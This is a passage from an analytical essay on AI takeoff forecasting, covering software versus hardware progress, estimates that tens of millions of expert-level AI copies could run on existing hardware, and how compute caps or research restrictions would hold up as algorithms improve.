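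While hardware keeps growing, it hardly matters to a predicted date which explanation is right, because developers get the 10.7-fold growth either way. It matters a great deal if hardware stops growing, because the corrected forecast would still have software improving threefold a year, even though some of that improvement might have stopped too. Cotra underestimated software progress during a hardware boom, and someone who applies the corrected rate to fixed hardware could easily overestimate it.

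### Millions of copies

The poor performance of new programs on old computers doesn't count against the overhang from cheap copies, because a newly trained AI already suits the hardware available at the time. Its developers have just used that hardware to create it.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies of a system as good as an expert AI researcher could run on existing hardware. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens per day's work is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computation than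 current ones. If it had to think for much longer, fewer copies could run.

Better software can increase the number further on the same machines. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Part of the drop came from cheaper hardware, but much of it came from software that does an old job with less compute. This is the comparison in Christiano's first match, and the new software does very well in it.

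Shared computing power and the difficulty of working in parallel limit what the copies can do together. If 20 million of them shared the cluster of 100,000 chips for their experiments, each could repeat the experiments in the Transformer paper about four times a year, and one project of 10²⁴ FLOP would use up the yearly share of computing power of about 6,000 copies. They would also lose time duplicating work and waiting for results. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten them.

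A further limit is work that the copies can't do at all. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let the same hardware run more AI researchers from gains that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. Research needs every task done, so adding copies helps less and less while people still have to do some of the tasks. Greater ability removes that limit by reducing the number of tasks left to people. The paper leaves the need for experiments to later work, so its model describes when AI can replace human researchers but not whether replacing them would be enough.

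A large overhang of copies is therefore likely even if the overhang in algorithms is small. Takeoff would then start abruptly, since a company could go from thousands of researchers to millions within weeks of finishing one training run. The length of the acceleration would still depend on the return to research and the size of the necessary experiments.

### Limits on training runs and on research

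Some proposals would slow AI down by banning training runs above a certain size. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The usual objection is that better algorithms will soon make such a limit useless. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so it would also restrict research on algorithms, though it calls such restrictions normally a bad idea.

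At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ after a little over four years. Forethought argues that if most gains have needed growing compute, a compute limit would last longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The limit would last about seven years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, and more than eleven if it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate for small models. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because 10²⁴ FLOP is far more than the 10¹⁸ behind the 13-month estimate, and scale-dependent methods already work well at 10²⁴.

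Other things could shorten it. Researchers who could no longer build larger models would look for methods that suit small ones. A limit on training also doesn't limit how long a finished model may run on a problem. Training models to reason improved them about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, and another gain of that size would reduce the hundredfold margin to tenfold.

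The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 and try to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to work less well than its supporters hope, because growing compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a badly made one might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than 1,000, and someone would surely try it. Anyone with a large enough computer could then find the method despite secrecy and restrictions on publishing.

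Barnett considers a different restriction, a limit on the compute that researchers may use for experiments. Since half of the innovations he studied needed so little compute, he concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. This is compatible with Forethought's argument, because a method can take little compute to discover and still be worth little to people who are not allowed to train large models. A country with few chips could have invented the Transformer but would have gained far less from it than a country with many.
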